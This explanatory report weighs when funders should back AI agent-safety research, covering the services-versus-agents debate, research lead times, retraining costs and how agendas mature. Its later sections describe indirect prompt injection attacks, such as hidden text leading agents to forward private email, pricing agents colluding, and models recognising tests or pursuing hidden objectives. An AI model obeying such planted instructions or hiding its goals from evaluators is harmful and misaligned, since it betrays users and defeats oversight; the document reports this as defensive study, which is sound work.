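# Research and Talent Lead Times and the Cost of Waiting for Evidence about AI Agents

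## Acting now or waiting for evidence about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. One example is a system that works for hours on a software fault, reading files, running tests and changing code. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Agent-safety work is research and engineering that addresses harms arising because AI systems act over many steps, alone or together. It needs trained people, research questions with workable methods, and organizations to employ the people and support the research, all of which take time to develop even when funding is available.

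Suppose a foundation must decide when to spend its AI safety money. Its staff do not know how much of AI in the coming years will be bounded services, such as translating a document on request, and how much will be agents that run for days without close supervision. If they fund agent specialists now and agents turn out to be marginal, they will have wasted grants and some years of other people's careers. If they wait until the answer is clear, the specialists may not exist when they are needed.

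### Services or agents

A services world is a future in which advanced AI is mostly a set of bounded services, each doing a defined task on request. The fullest account is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler started from how people make AI, whereas earlier writers had mostly pictured very advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. AI research and development consists of separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. If AI comes to automate human tasks in general, it will gradually automate these too, and progress will speed up. This doesn't require a system that rewrites itself, because the improvement happens across the whole development process. Drexler sees agents as one output of that process ("agents are not central, they are products", from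 his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, 2018).

In Drexler's picture, generality comes from the service of developing new services, rather than being built into a single agent able to do anything. When a client needs something that no existing system does, developers and their AI tools build a system that does it.

Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about law, geology and psychology, but its task is to turn one text into another, and the task ends there. Self-preservation and gathering resources, the goals that worry people most in powerful agents, would only make such a system worse at its work. Drexler still expected people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and he expected competition to push tactical control towards machines in markets and on battlefields, where reaction time matters. He saw little reason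 for people to give up strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can weigh a machine's advice before acting on it.

An agentic world is a future in which AI agents do much of the important work, acting for long periods with little supervision. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions) gave reasons to expect one. It argued against a proposal by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky that advanced AI could remain a "tool". Tools and agents both work out which action would score best, but a tool only displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it proposes a route but does not drive the car.

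Gwern's first argument is economic. It relies on Amdahl's law, the rule that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If a human check takes half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the overall speed. The better the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves the program suggested, and from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

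The second argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to try next will learn better than one that cannot. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, began by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

This second argument probably proves less than it seems to. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a neural network's selection of which part of an input to process most closely. A translation service can take many such actions and still stop when it finishes the page, and Drexler held that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, fits comfortably inside a services world. So even if Gwern is entirely right about learning, a funder would learn little from it about how long future systems will run unsupervised. The economic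 argument does bear on that question, and the two are closer on it than their titles suggest, since Drexler conceded the case for removing humans from fast tactical decisions. They disagree about whether the pressure to remove humans extends to slow and weighty decisions.

Both sides can cite later events. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought that his model fitted the facts "quite well", although large language models had turned out very unlike anything he had anticipated. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, points out that AI companies are building agents on purpose, because users want them and it makes business sense. Both can be right, since agents can be a popular product in an economy where most AI work is still request and reply. Such a mixture seems more likely than an economy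 with only one kind of AI work, which leaves the funder uncertain about the proportions.

### Work that depends on the answer

What should be funded still depends a good deal on how much AI use involves agents. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, includes traceable identity, multi-agent stability and interruptibility among its principles. These concern whether investigators can tell which agent took an action and on whose behalf, whether a group of agents stays safe when each one looks safe alone, and whether an operator can halt an agent partway through a job without making things worse. If AI use consisted of translation requests, these problems would almost disappear, because the provider knows who sent each request, the systems hardly interact, and stopping the service only requires no longer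 sending it text.

Other research matters more if AI develops as a set of services. Drexler lists among the dangers services that empower bad actors, applications that people find seductive and addictive, and collections of services that begin to behave like an agent although nobody designed one. He thought the problem of what AI systems might choose to do was relatively tractable, and that the harder questions were about what people would choose to do with them. That favours research on detecting malicious users, which he said deserved emphasis, and on products that hold people's attention against their interests.

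Malicious users will exist in either world, so a specialist in catching them will keep most of her value. The value of a specialist in the stability of large populations of agents depends much more on which world arrives. Even so, Drexler saw uses for the study of agents in a world that could do without the risky ones, because it could show how to give an agent a properly bounded task and when a combination of design and task becomes dangerous.

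### The case for waiting

A wait-and-see approach means holding back specialized spending until evidence shows which risks are real. The best reason for waiting is that people who specialize early may choose the wrong risk and put money, and often their own training, into a problem that never arises in the form they studied.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been the most persistent defender of waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he argued that people will know more later and will have more resources then if they save now. He also said that people who usefully anticipate problems tend to have a concrete design to work from, while safety researchers had only abstract descriptions. He added that years of premature alarm could lead the public to ignore the problem when it becomes acute. He asked his interviewers to imagine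 people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war. For these reasons, he favored waiting by default and put the burden of proof on anyone who claims an exception.

Hanson recognized one exception. If advanced AI arrived suddenly, in one place, and already beyond anyone's influence, early work would be the only work possible. He thought this unlikely because most innovation comes in many small steps, which give warning. He returned to the subject in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), where he remarked that the conversation had grown much larger and that no one in it had engaged him on the point for years.

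Other people have supplied parts of the argument for waiting without necessarily sharing its conclusion. Karnofsky suggested that a tool AI might help so much with designing a safe agent that all the earlier theory on that question would become moot. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialization go well, with effects that he could foresee and that would last until today. It is hard to think of much he could have done. Garfinkel also observed that most of the writing on catastrophic AI accidents came before the rise of deep learning, the method behind current systems, which trains large neural networks on data. He was not arguing for delay, though. He said he was fairly optimistic about safety work, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were doing it with the very long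 term in view.

Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, made the complaint about deep learning more specific. The early arguments that had impressed him seemed to be about something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect reasoner, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that devised its own rules of thumb. Current systems look like neither, though he allowed that some of the old concerns still apply.

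So the worry about preparing for the wrong risk has, to some extent, already come true once. Drexler's experience is further evidence for it. His report came out in January 2019, and a month later OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He had spent years thinking about how people would organize advanced AI, and arguably got much of that right, but he did not foresee the technology. A laboratory that had hired and trained its staff around the systems he expected would have had to redo much of that work.

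Some of Hanson's reasons for waiting have held up better than others. When he asked for concrete designs, there were few to study, but by late 2026 agents are commercial products that any research group can examine. He also believed in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century off, perhaps several. Much of his confidence in waiting depended on that estimate, though the objection about specializing in the wrong risk does not.

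### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes what is usually called the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not resolve the dilemma.

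They had governments in mind, but the risks of acting early and of waiting compare differently for someone who funds research. A premature law binds everyone and can be hard to repeal. The loss from a premature research programme is real but limited to its grants and some years of a few people's working lives. Acting too early is therefore more often the smaller mistake for a funder than for a legislator.

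The evidence may never become clear, even for those who wait, although Hanson expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world, and that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than they once did, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. They add that agents give people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. This is not purely an argument for starting early, because misleading tests also make it harder for researchers who have already started to know whether they are working on the right problem.

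### Lead time and the latest start date

In the same interview, Hanson conceded to AI Impacts that it makes sense to build a field, but only shortly before somebody will use it. He said the time it takes to build one should roughly match the time until people need it. He disagreed with the safety researchers of 2019 about timing, because he thought they were early by a factor of ten or a thousand.

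Lead time is the time from a decision to build a capacity until that capacity does useful work. For a research team the clock starts when the funder commits and stops when the team produces results that someone can use, which may be long after the first salaries go out. The latest start date follows by subtraction:

latest start date = date of need − lead time

Suppose a funder expects that in 30 months it will need a team that can test long-running agents, and that recruiting the team, training it and getting it working takes 24 months. To have the team ready in time, the funder must start within 6 months, whatever the evidence shows by then. If clear evidence arrives in month 12 and the funder only then commits, on the same day, the team will be ready in month 36, which is 6 months late even though the evidence arrived 18 months before the team was needed.

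If the lead time were 9 months and everything else, including the risk and the evidence, stayed the same, the latest start date would move to month 21. The evidence would arrive nine months earlier, in month 12, so wait-and-see would be the sensible policy. A latest start date shows only how long the decision can wait without making the team late. Whether the team is worth its cost also depends on how likely the need is and how much harm the team could prevent.

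The date of need is the less certain of the two inputs. As of late 2026, many people use agents, and some agents have already caused serious incidents. It is still unclear how much autonomy companies and governments will give them, which failures will dominate, and which of today's safety methods will work on later systems, so month 30 is a guess. Lead times are easier to estimate because some researchers who changed fields and some founders who built organizations recorded how long it took.

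## How long it takes to retrain researchers

A software engineer who joins an agent-safety team can do useful work within a few months if somebody else has designed the experiments, but she may need years before she is ready to decide what the team studies. A funder who asks how long it takes to train a researcher therefore has to specify what work the researcher will do.

This section distinguishes three levels of research competence. Someone who runs experiments takes a question from a supervisor, builds the test, and notices when a surprising result comes from a bug. Someone who leads a project chooses the question, drops it if it proves unproductive, and defends the answer to skeptics. Someone who sets direction decides what several other researchers will work on, usually for longer than a single project.

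For example, a team might test whether an agent tidying a company's files will delete records it has no permission to touch. The person running the experiment builds the pretend company and scores what the agent does. The project lead decides whether this kind of deletion is worth testing and whether the pretend company is realistic enough. The person setting the team's direction chooses to study permissions rather than, for example, how agents pass instructions to one another.

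### Running experiments on someone else's agenda

ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety, runs full time for four to five weeks. Participants build small neural networks, study how transformers (the type of network behind current language models) work internally, train systems by trial and reward, and write evaluations. They arrive able to program and comfortable with basic linear algebra and probability, skills that a good software engineer mostly has. So the organizers think people with this background can learn these techniques in about a month.

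A software engineer who moves into testing AI agents can use many of her old skills, because much of a test is ordinary software: an isolated machine, a simulated email server and a log of every action. She mostly lacks judgement about experiments. She has to learn how many runs make a result believable, how much a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour, and how to tell whether the agent has recognized that it is being tested. People learn these things by doing a project under someone who already knows them, which takes longer than a course.

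Fellowships give some idea of how long retraining takes. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, the AI company Anthropic pays outside engineers and researchers to do safety research with mentors from its staff. The fellowship lasted six months at first and four in later rounds. Anthropic reports that more than 80% of fellows produced a paper and more than 40% of the first cohort joined the company full time. This suggests that a capable newcomer with a mentor can finish a piece of research in about half a year.

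These figures are probably close to the best case, and a lot depends on the word "capable". Anthropic chose the fellows from a large pool of applicants, some of whom had done research before. It supplied mentors and computing power, and it counted the papers itself. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would help separate the programme's effect from that of selection. Lead time also ends only when somebody uses a result, and producing a paper is a looser standard than that.

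People from other backgrounds differ more in how much they have to learn than in how they learn it. A machine-learning researcher already has the experimental habits and may need only a month or two to get used to agents, tools and isolated test machines. A security specialist knows how an intruder moves through a network and how to contain one, but may never have had to draw a conclusion from a system that behaves differently each time it runs. Academics from other fields vary most. An experimental physicist who writes code every day is close to the machine-learning researcher, while a philosopher or legal scholar who has never programmed has to learn the engineer's skills first.

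### Leading a project

MATS, a programme that began as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs each participant with an established researcher for ten to twelve weeks, depending on the year. Many participants then continue for about six more months. Those who do both spend eight or nine months on research, and by the end they often choose at least some of the questions they work on.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports the programme staff's survey of early participants. Of the 72 people who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, either in jobs or independently, and 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. The 72 were 46% of the alumni the staff approached, and people whose careers have gone well are probably more willing to reply. If none of the others were doing alignment research, the share would be about 36% (78% of 46%), so the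 true figure is presumably between 36% and 78%.

Neither percentage shows how many alumni can lead a project. Someone can work in safety for years carrying out other people's ideas, and someone else may have led projects elsewhere before MATS accepted them. People's starting points probably differ more at this level than at the one below. An academic from another field who has taken several studies from a vague idea to a finished paper has already learned when to give up on a question, and mostly needs to learn the subject and the tools. Many software engineers have also led large projects, but usually ones where someone could describe the finished product at the start. Nine to eighteen months seems reasonable for the academic to reach this level, and one to two years for the engineer.

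Admission schedules can also delay retraining. Cohorts begin on fixed dates and applications close months earlier, so a person who decides to change fields just after a deadline may wait half a year to start. A shortage of supervisors limits how many people can start at once.

### Setting direction for others

A fellowship of a few months is too short to teach someone to set research direction. Most people who do it took a doctorate and then spent years leading projects, some of which failed, until they could guess fairly well which questions were worth several people's time. An engineer with no research experience might need four to six years, which is further ahead than many AI safety funders plan.

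The obvious way to shorten retraining is to recruit someone who already directs research in a neighbouring subject. She already has experience managing a portfolio of uncertain projects, and has to learn only the new subject. Whether this works depends on how much of a researcher's judgement still applies in the new subject. There is a good deal of evidence about that, but almost none of it comes from AI safety.

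### The pivot penalty

The largest study, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., *Nature*, 2025), covers 25.8 million scientific papers. It examines how the impact of a researcher's new work relates to the size of the pivot, meaning the distance between that work and their earlier work.

They measured distance through references. For each new paper they recorded which journals its references came from and in what proportions, and did the same for the author's papers of the preceding three years. They then compared the two lists with cosine similarity, a number that equals 1 when the proportions match exactly and 0 when the lists have nothing in common:

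pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity (new references, earlier references)

Suppose a researcher has always drawn half her references from journal A and half from journal B. A new paper with the same mixture has a pivot size of 0. If the new paper draws half from B and half from C, the pivot size is 0.5, and if it cites only C and D, the pivot size is 1.

Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, where researchers stayed closest to their earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots.

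Some of that gap reflects which researchers change subject. Those whose work is going badly have more reason to switch, and they might have written little-cited papers in any subject. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with the same researcher's other papers, the penalty shrank but did not disappear. A funder should therefore expect some loss when a given researcher changes subject, but one smaller than the raw gap.

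Comparing a researcher's own papers can still mislead, because she may move to a new topic when her ideas have run dry. The study therefore looked at researchers who had built on a paper that was later retracted but had not written it themselves. A retraction pushes people away from a line of work for reasons unrelated to their own talent or timing. These researchers moved further than comparable colleagues, and the impact of their work fell. This is better evidence that moving itself does harm, although a retraction may also damage the standing or funding of others working in the area.

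An anonymous referee raised further doubts about the working paper in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The referee praised the data but thought that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, and that fields might be a better basis than journals for measuring distance. The last objection matters a good deal for AI because machine-learning researchers of every kind cite the same few conferences. Someone who moved from image recognition to the behaviour of groups of agents might therefore hardly register as having pivoted. A security specialist who cites different conferences would appear to have pivoted much further, even if their daily work with agents resembled their old job.

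When funders choose someone to set research direction, it is reasonable to consider how likely that person is to write a paper in the most highly cited 5%, since one good choice of subject can be worth more than many competent experiments. This matters less when they choose someone to run the experiments, for example by repeating a known test on each new model. Nothing in Hill and colleagues' results suggests that researchers who move far from their earlier work cannot do this well.

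### COVID-19

The penalty might exist because newcomers compete with people who have spent twenty years on the subject. If so, it might not apply to agent safety, because nobody has worked on the safety of language-model agents for that long. The pandemic offers a test, because nobody had worked on COVID-19 at the beginning of 2020 either.

Researchers responded to COVID-19 extremely fast. Hill and colleagues found that by May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about the disease. When the danger became obvious, a very large number of scientists changed what they were working on within four or five months, even though nobody had trained COVID-19 specialists in advance. Almost no other case gives as much support to Hanson's argument for waiting, which is that people can save their resources and respond when the problem is in front of them.

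But the penalty persisted even for COVID-19, a subject that was new to everyone. Among the COVID-19 papers, the high-impact rate fell by 61% from the smallest pivots to the largest, compared with a 70% fall, from 7.4% to 2.2%, in the full set of papers. The researchers whose earlier work was closest to COVID-19 did best. The novelty of agents is therefore a poor reason to think that any clever person can switch to them with little penalty.

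The pandemic response also drew on an enormous pool of people who needed little retraining. Virologists, epidemiologists and intensive-care doctors had trained for decades at public expense and already had laboratories and patients. The comparable pool for AI agents is also large and includes machine-learning researchers and security engineers. How much retraining they would need depends on which problems turn out to matter. If the main problem is agents that break out of their permitted systems, security engineers are the equivalent of the virologists. It is less clear who would fill that role if the main problem is the collective behaviour of many agents that each look safe alone.

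The 4.5% is also based on a count of papers, and a paper more often marks the start of a researcher's usefulness than the end. A funder who read the figure as proof that a research field takes four months to build would be counting everyone who had joined the field, including people only starting to be useful.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Scientists hardly needed to be paid to take an interest in COVID-19, but in ordinary times funders have to offer them something. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much they must offer, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

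Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also issues calls that set money aside for a narrow topic, such as new technology for studying the microbes in the human body. Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications to measure how far the scientist would have to move, then looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. If scientists pass up large sums when the topic is distant and accept small ones when it is near, the difference can be used to estimate how much money it takes to get them to move. Across more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the scientist applied in about 5 of every 10,000.

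Similarity to their earlier work affected whether researchers applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Researchers responded only slightly to larger sums.

In the online appendix, Myers estimated that a scientist would need roughly a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding to take on a project one standard deviation further from earlier work. He illustrated the distance with a team that had just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Its possible next projects, spread over about two standard deviations, included a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. All of these projects were still about viruses, so a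 scientist would need the fourfold increase to make even quite a small change of subject.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), which appeared a year before the article, estimated that scientists would expect around $4 million before making a 30% change in what they studied. The fourfold comparison is the better one to rely on because the dollar figure comes from an earlier stage of the work.

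The NIH costs don't translate directly into salaries for agent-safety researchers. NIH money pays for whole laboratories, where a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for another topic, while a machine-learning researcher can mostly keep the same computers. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fund areas where the agency had no active grants. If scientists had been avoiding those areas because they disliked them, part of the cost reflects that dislike. AI safety programmes, by contrast, turn away many people who want to make the move. The high cost probably applies to the senior person a funder most needs, who has a laboratory, a reputation and students in another subject.

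In the same article, Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and concluded that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it. To estimate productivity, he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The fellowship figures lack such a comparison. A narrow call for agent-safety proposals might similarly attract better people than a general one, though the cost per person would look alarming.

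In the 2019 summary, Myers reported that winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the call, but that both effects faded after four to five years. That is long enough if the funder needs a team in 30 months. But if a researcher takes three years to become good at setting direction, the funder gets only a year or two of that skill before the researcher drifts back to the old subject.

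Myers also said in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always paid for results. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program come close to filling that gap for people early in their careers, because they pay for months of work in which retraining the participant is much of the result. Established researchers who run laboratories have fewer such offers.

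### Moving early in a career

If researchers lose out when they change fields because they leave their expertise behind, people with little expertise should lose little by moving. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. Of the applicants, 38.5% wanted to enter a different field from that of their last degree.

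Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between fields by comparing the words in about ten million abstracts. On their scale, a move from computer hardware to computer science theory is 0.07, one from physics to astronomy is 0.32, and one from psychology to neuroscience is 0.64. The average pivot was 0.305, about as large as the move from physics to astronomy.

Applicants who moved that far had a 5.3% lower chance of admission than similar applicants who stayed in their field. This penalty was small, taking 0.8 of a percentage point off the usual 15% chance, about as much as a drop of 0.06 in an undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale. A letter from a recommender in the new field seemed to remove roughly three-quarters of the penalty, although under the main measure of distance this result could have been due to chance. Mentored programmes may help people change fields partly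 because they provide someone in the new field who can vouch for them.

Once enrolled, the average pivoter had a 10.7% lower "graduation hazard", which is the chance that a student who has not yet graduated will do so at any given moment. This is the closest that any of the findings about pivots comes to a measurement of time. If the hazard were constant and everyone eventually finished, the expected time to a degree would rise by about 12%, or eight months on a doctorate of five and a half years. In practice most students finish within a fairly narrow period, so the lower hazard implies a shorter delay, perhaps two or three months. Some of the difference in hazard may also come from students who never graduate.

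Larger moves were associated with lower hazards. If the relationship in Xiang and colleagues' model holds across the whole scale, the hazard is about 3% lower for a move as large as hardware to theory and about 21% lower for one as large as psychology to neuroscience. A computer scientist's move to agent safety is probably nearer the small end of the scale.

The pivoters who enrolled published about as much as their fellow students and were cited about as often. They were no more likely to produce an exceptional paper, so there is no sign that outsiders bring a special advantage. The results come from one university and cover only people whom an admissions committee had already judged likely to succeed. Xiang and colleagues suspect that this selection makes the penalties after enrolment look smaller than they are, and they do not claim that pivoting itself caused pivoters to graduate more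 slowly.

Other evidence makes it doubtful that funders should retrain only younger researchers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others in roughly the first twelve years of a career, but more than others after that. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that a researcher's papers attracted 25.7% more citations when the researcher became more specialized by one standard deviation, and that this advantage shrank with experience. Both patterns could arise because experienced researchers bring more knowledge to a new topic, or because only the most secure older scientists dare to move. The distance between a researcher's current topic and the new one looks like a better guide to whom to retrain than the researcher's age.

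### From impact and money to months

These studies measure citations, grant money and admissions. Apart from the graduation figures, they don't measure how long a person takes to become useful, and most of the researchers in them were not working on machine learning. A lower rate of highly cited papers could mean either that a newcomer is slow for two years and then as good as anyone, or that she never catches up, and the difference matters a great deal to a funder with a deadline.

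These findings help rank the estimates of retraining time. Since the impact of researchers' work falls the further they move from their previous field, even when the subject is new, a machine-learning researcher should generally need less time than a philosopher, and the difference should widen as the job demands more judgement. The findings also suggest that a funder cannot speed up retraining simply by offering more money, because scientists require a great deal of it to move to a distant topic they dislike and may not stay.

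The table at the end gives ranges in months. They assume that the person has already been recruited and works full time under a competent supervisor, and they do not account for help from AI systems. The top row gives the stated lengths of actual programmes. The other rows are judgements. The estimates for the first two levels draw on those programme lengths, while those for the third draw on little more than ordinary academic careers. Each range covers the typical good recruit, and some people will fall outside it. For instance, a machine-learning researcher who has already run a laboratory could set direction for an agent-safety group sooner than the 18 months shown.

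Errors in estimating how long people take to learn to set direction matter most. Suppose the foundation allows 24 months to get its team working, as in the earlier example, and intends to retrain everyone. It can have people running experiments by month 6 and perhaps a project lead by month 12. But if the person who will set direction starts as a security specialist, he may need all 24 months to retrain, and the others will have spent much of that time on questions chosen before anyone was qualified to choose them. The foundation would do better to look for one person who already sets direction in or very near agent safety, and to retrain the rest of the team around her.

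| Starting point | Runs experiments on someone else's agenda | Leads a project | Sets direction for others | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in current programmes | 1 (ARENA); 4–6 (Anthropic Fellows Program) | 8–9 (MATS with a six-month extension) | No comparable programme | Stated programme lengths, not measured time to competence |
| Machine-learning researcher | 1–2 | 4–9 | 18–36 | Judgement |
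| Security specialist | 2–5 | 9–18 | 24–48 | Judgement |
| Software engineer | 2–5 | 12–24 | 48–72 | Judgement |
| Academic in another field | 3–8 | 9–18 | 24–48 | Judgement |

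## How long it takes to build a research agenda

Even if a foundation hires a good research director and a capable team, most of them may have little to do because nobody has worked out how to measure the problem they came to study. They need a research agenda, which is a set of linked questions, with methods and test beds, that several people can work on. A test bed is a controlled setting for experiments, such as a simulated office where an agent can delete files without harming anyone.

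Four events in the life of a research agenda can usually be dated: somebody states the problem clearly enough for others to work on it, somebody builds a test bed, a method works on the test bed, and a developer applies a method to a system available to customers. The last date matters most to a funder because the lead time runs until then. The problem may remain after that date, because developers sometimes adopt methods that work badly.

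### Hidden instructions in what an agent reads

Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize her unread email, and one message contains a line telling the agent to forward her private correspondence to a stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the problem in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that text on a web page, invisible to the visitor, could take control of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The attack works because outside material and the user's request both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. The researchers found no effective defence against it.

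*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the first test bed ten months later and also proposed defences. The test bed covered applications that read outside text, rather than agents that take many actions. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released one for agents, *AgentDojo*, in June 2024. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency, and gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, while the experimenter plants malicious text in what the agent reads. Pairing tasks with attacks gives 629 tests. Ordinary code checks whether the money moved or the email went out, because the planted text might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

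Attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of these tests, and adding a second program to detect attacks cut the rate to 8%. The test bed therefore had a working defense from the day it appeared, but nobody had written the attacks to evade the detector, which made them easier to stop. Debenedetti and colleagues expected that stopping attackers who adapt to a defense would probably take a breakthrough.

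OpenAI reached the last milestone in July 2024, when it released GPT-4o mini, 17 months after Greshake and colleagues described the problem. OpenAI said this was the first model to use its "instruction hierarchy", a way of training a model to rank instructions by where they come from (quoted in Willison, 2024). However, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the method had little impact on common attacks, as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*.

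Google's later attempt did better. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. Across three kinds of attack on two tasks, the average success rate fell from about 89% on Gemini 2.0 to about 42% on Gemini 2.5. One attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting the malicious text until it works, still succeeded 94.6% of the time on a calendar task that had been left out of the training. Ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information cut that rate to 6.2%. Such a warning is awkward in a real product, since people sometimes want their assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

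Indirect prompt injection remains an open problem in 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to a model family that its developer had trained against this kind of attack.

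These attackers knew more than real ones usually would, including the whole conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger. But 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier test of twelve published defences against attackers who knew how each one worked. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found almost no successful attacks. Companies that build agents now say that changes to the model alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Some newer defences therefore limit what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it.

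### Many agents at once

Research on the safety of many interacting agents is older but has made less progress. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work on cooperation among AI systems, published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The report sorts possible failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (their goals clash) and collusion (they cooperate against the interests of the people around them). An example of collusion is that two shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high, although neither owner asked for it. The report also covers conditions that make these failures more likely, such as agents knowing different things or competition favouring the more ruthless ones.

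The start date of this agenda is a matter of judgement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes its subject as close to cooperative AI, a field whose early papers date from 2020 and 2021, and builds on a 2006 discussion of failures specific to groups of agents. The year 2020 seems a fair starting point because people began work then, though someone who wants a statement about today's kind of agent would choose February 2025, when the paper was published.

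Test beds followed quickly. In 2021 DeepMind released Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations in which small agents, trained by trial and reward, have to interact successfully with agents they did not encounter in training. By 2024 researchers had built GovSim, a similar test bed for language models. Several agents share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, and can discuss how much each will take. Most groups emptied the lake. The fish lasted longer when researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, so a method had worked on a test bed, though one that was small and fairly simple.

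Few developers, if any, seem to have taken the last step of applying such a method to a deployed population of agents. This is probably partly because no single company is clearly responsible for the problem. Google can retrain Gemini when an email tricks it, but it cannot retrain the other companies' agents that Gemini interacts with. Success is also harder to define. A test can check whether an agent forwarded a password, but judging whether a market of agents has become unstable requires some agreement about what a healthy market looks like. The subject is no longer hypothetical, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

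### Looking inside a model before its release

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, rather than its outward behaviour. Its most direct use for agent safety is in auditing a model before release. A developer wants to know whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, or pursues a goal it does not mention, and its behaviour may not reveal either.

The proposal to use interpretability to catch problems in a finished model before deploying it dates from November 2019 at the latest. That month, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, published an account of the views of Chris Olah, who led interpretability work at OpenAI and hoped developers could use it this way. At the time, Olah and his colleagues mostly studied networks that classify images.

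The tools for language models took years. In 2023 several groups showed that a method called a sparse autoencoder could break a small language model's internal activity into pieces that people could often interpret, and in May 2024 Anthropic did the same with one of its commercial models. Nobody had yet shown that this helped people audit a model. Anthropic built a suitable test in March 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, some of them with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed.

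By September 2025 Anthropic was using interpretability in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found internal signs that the model recognized when it was being tested, and when they suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This use came nearly six years after the idea was published.

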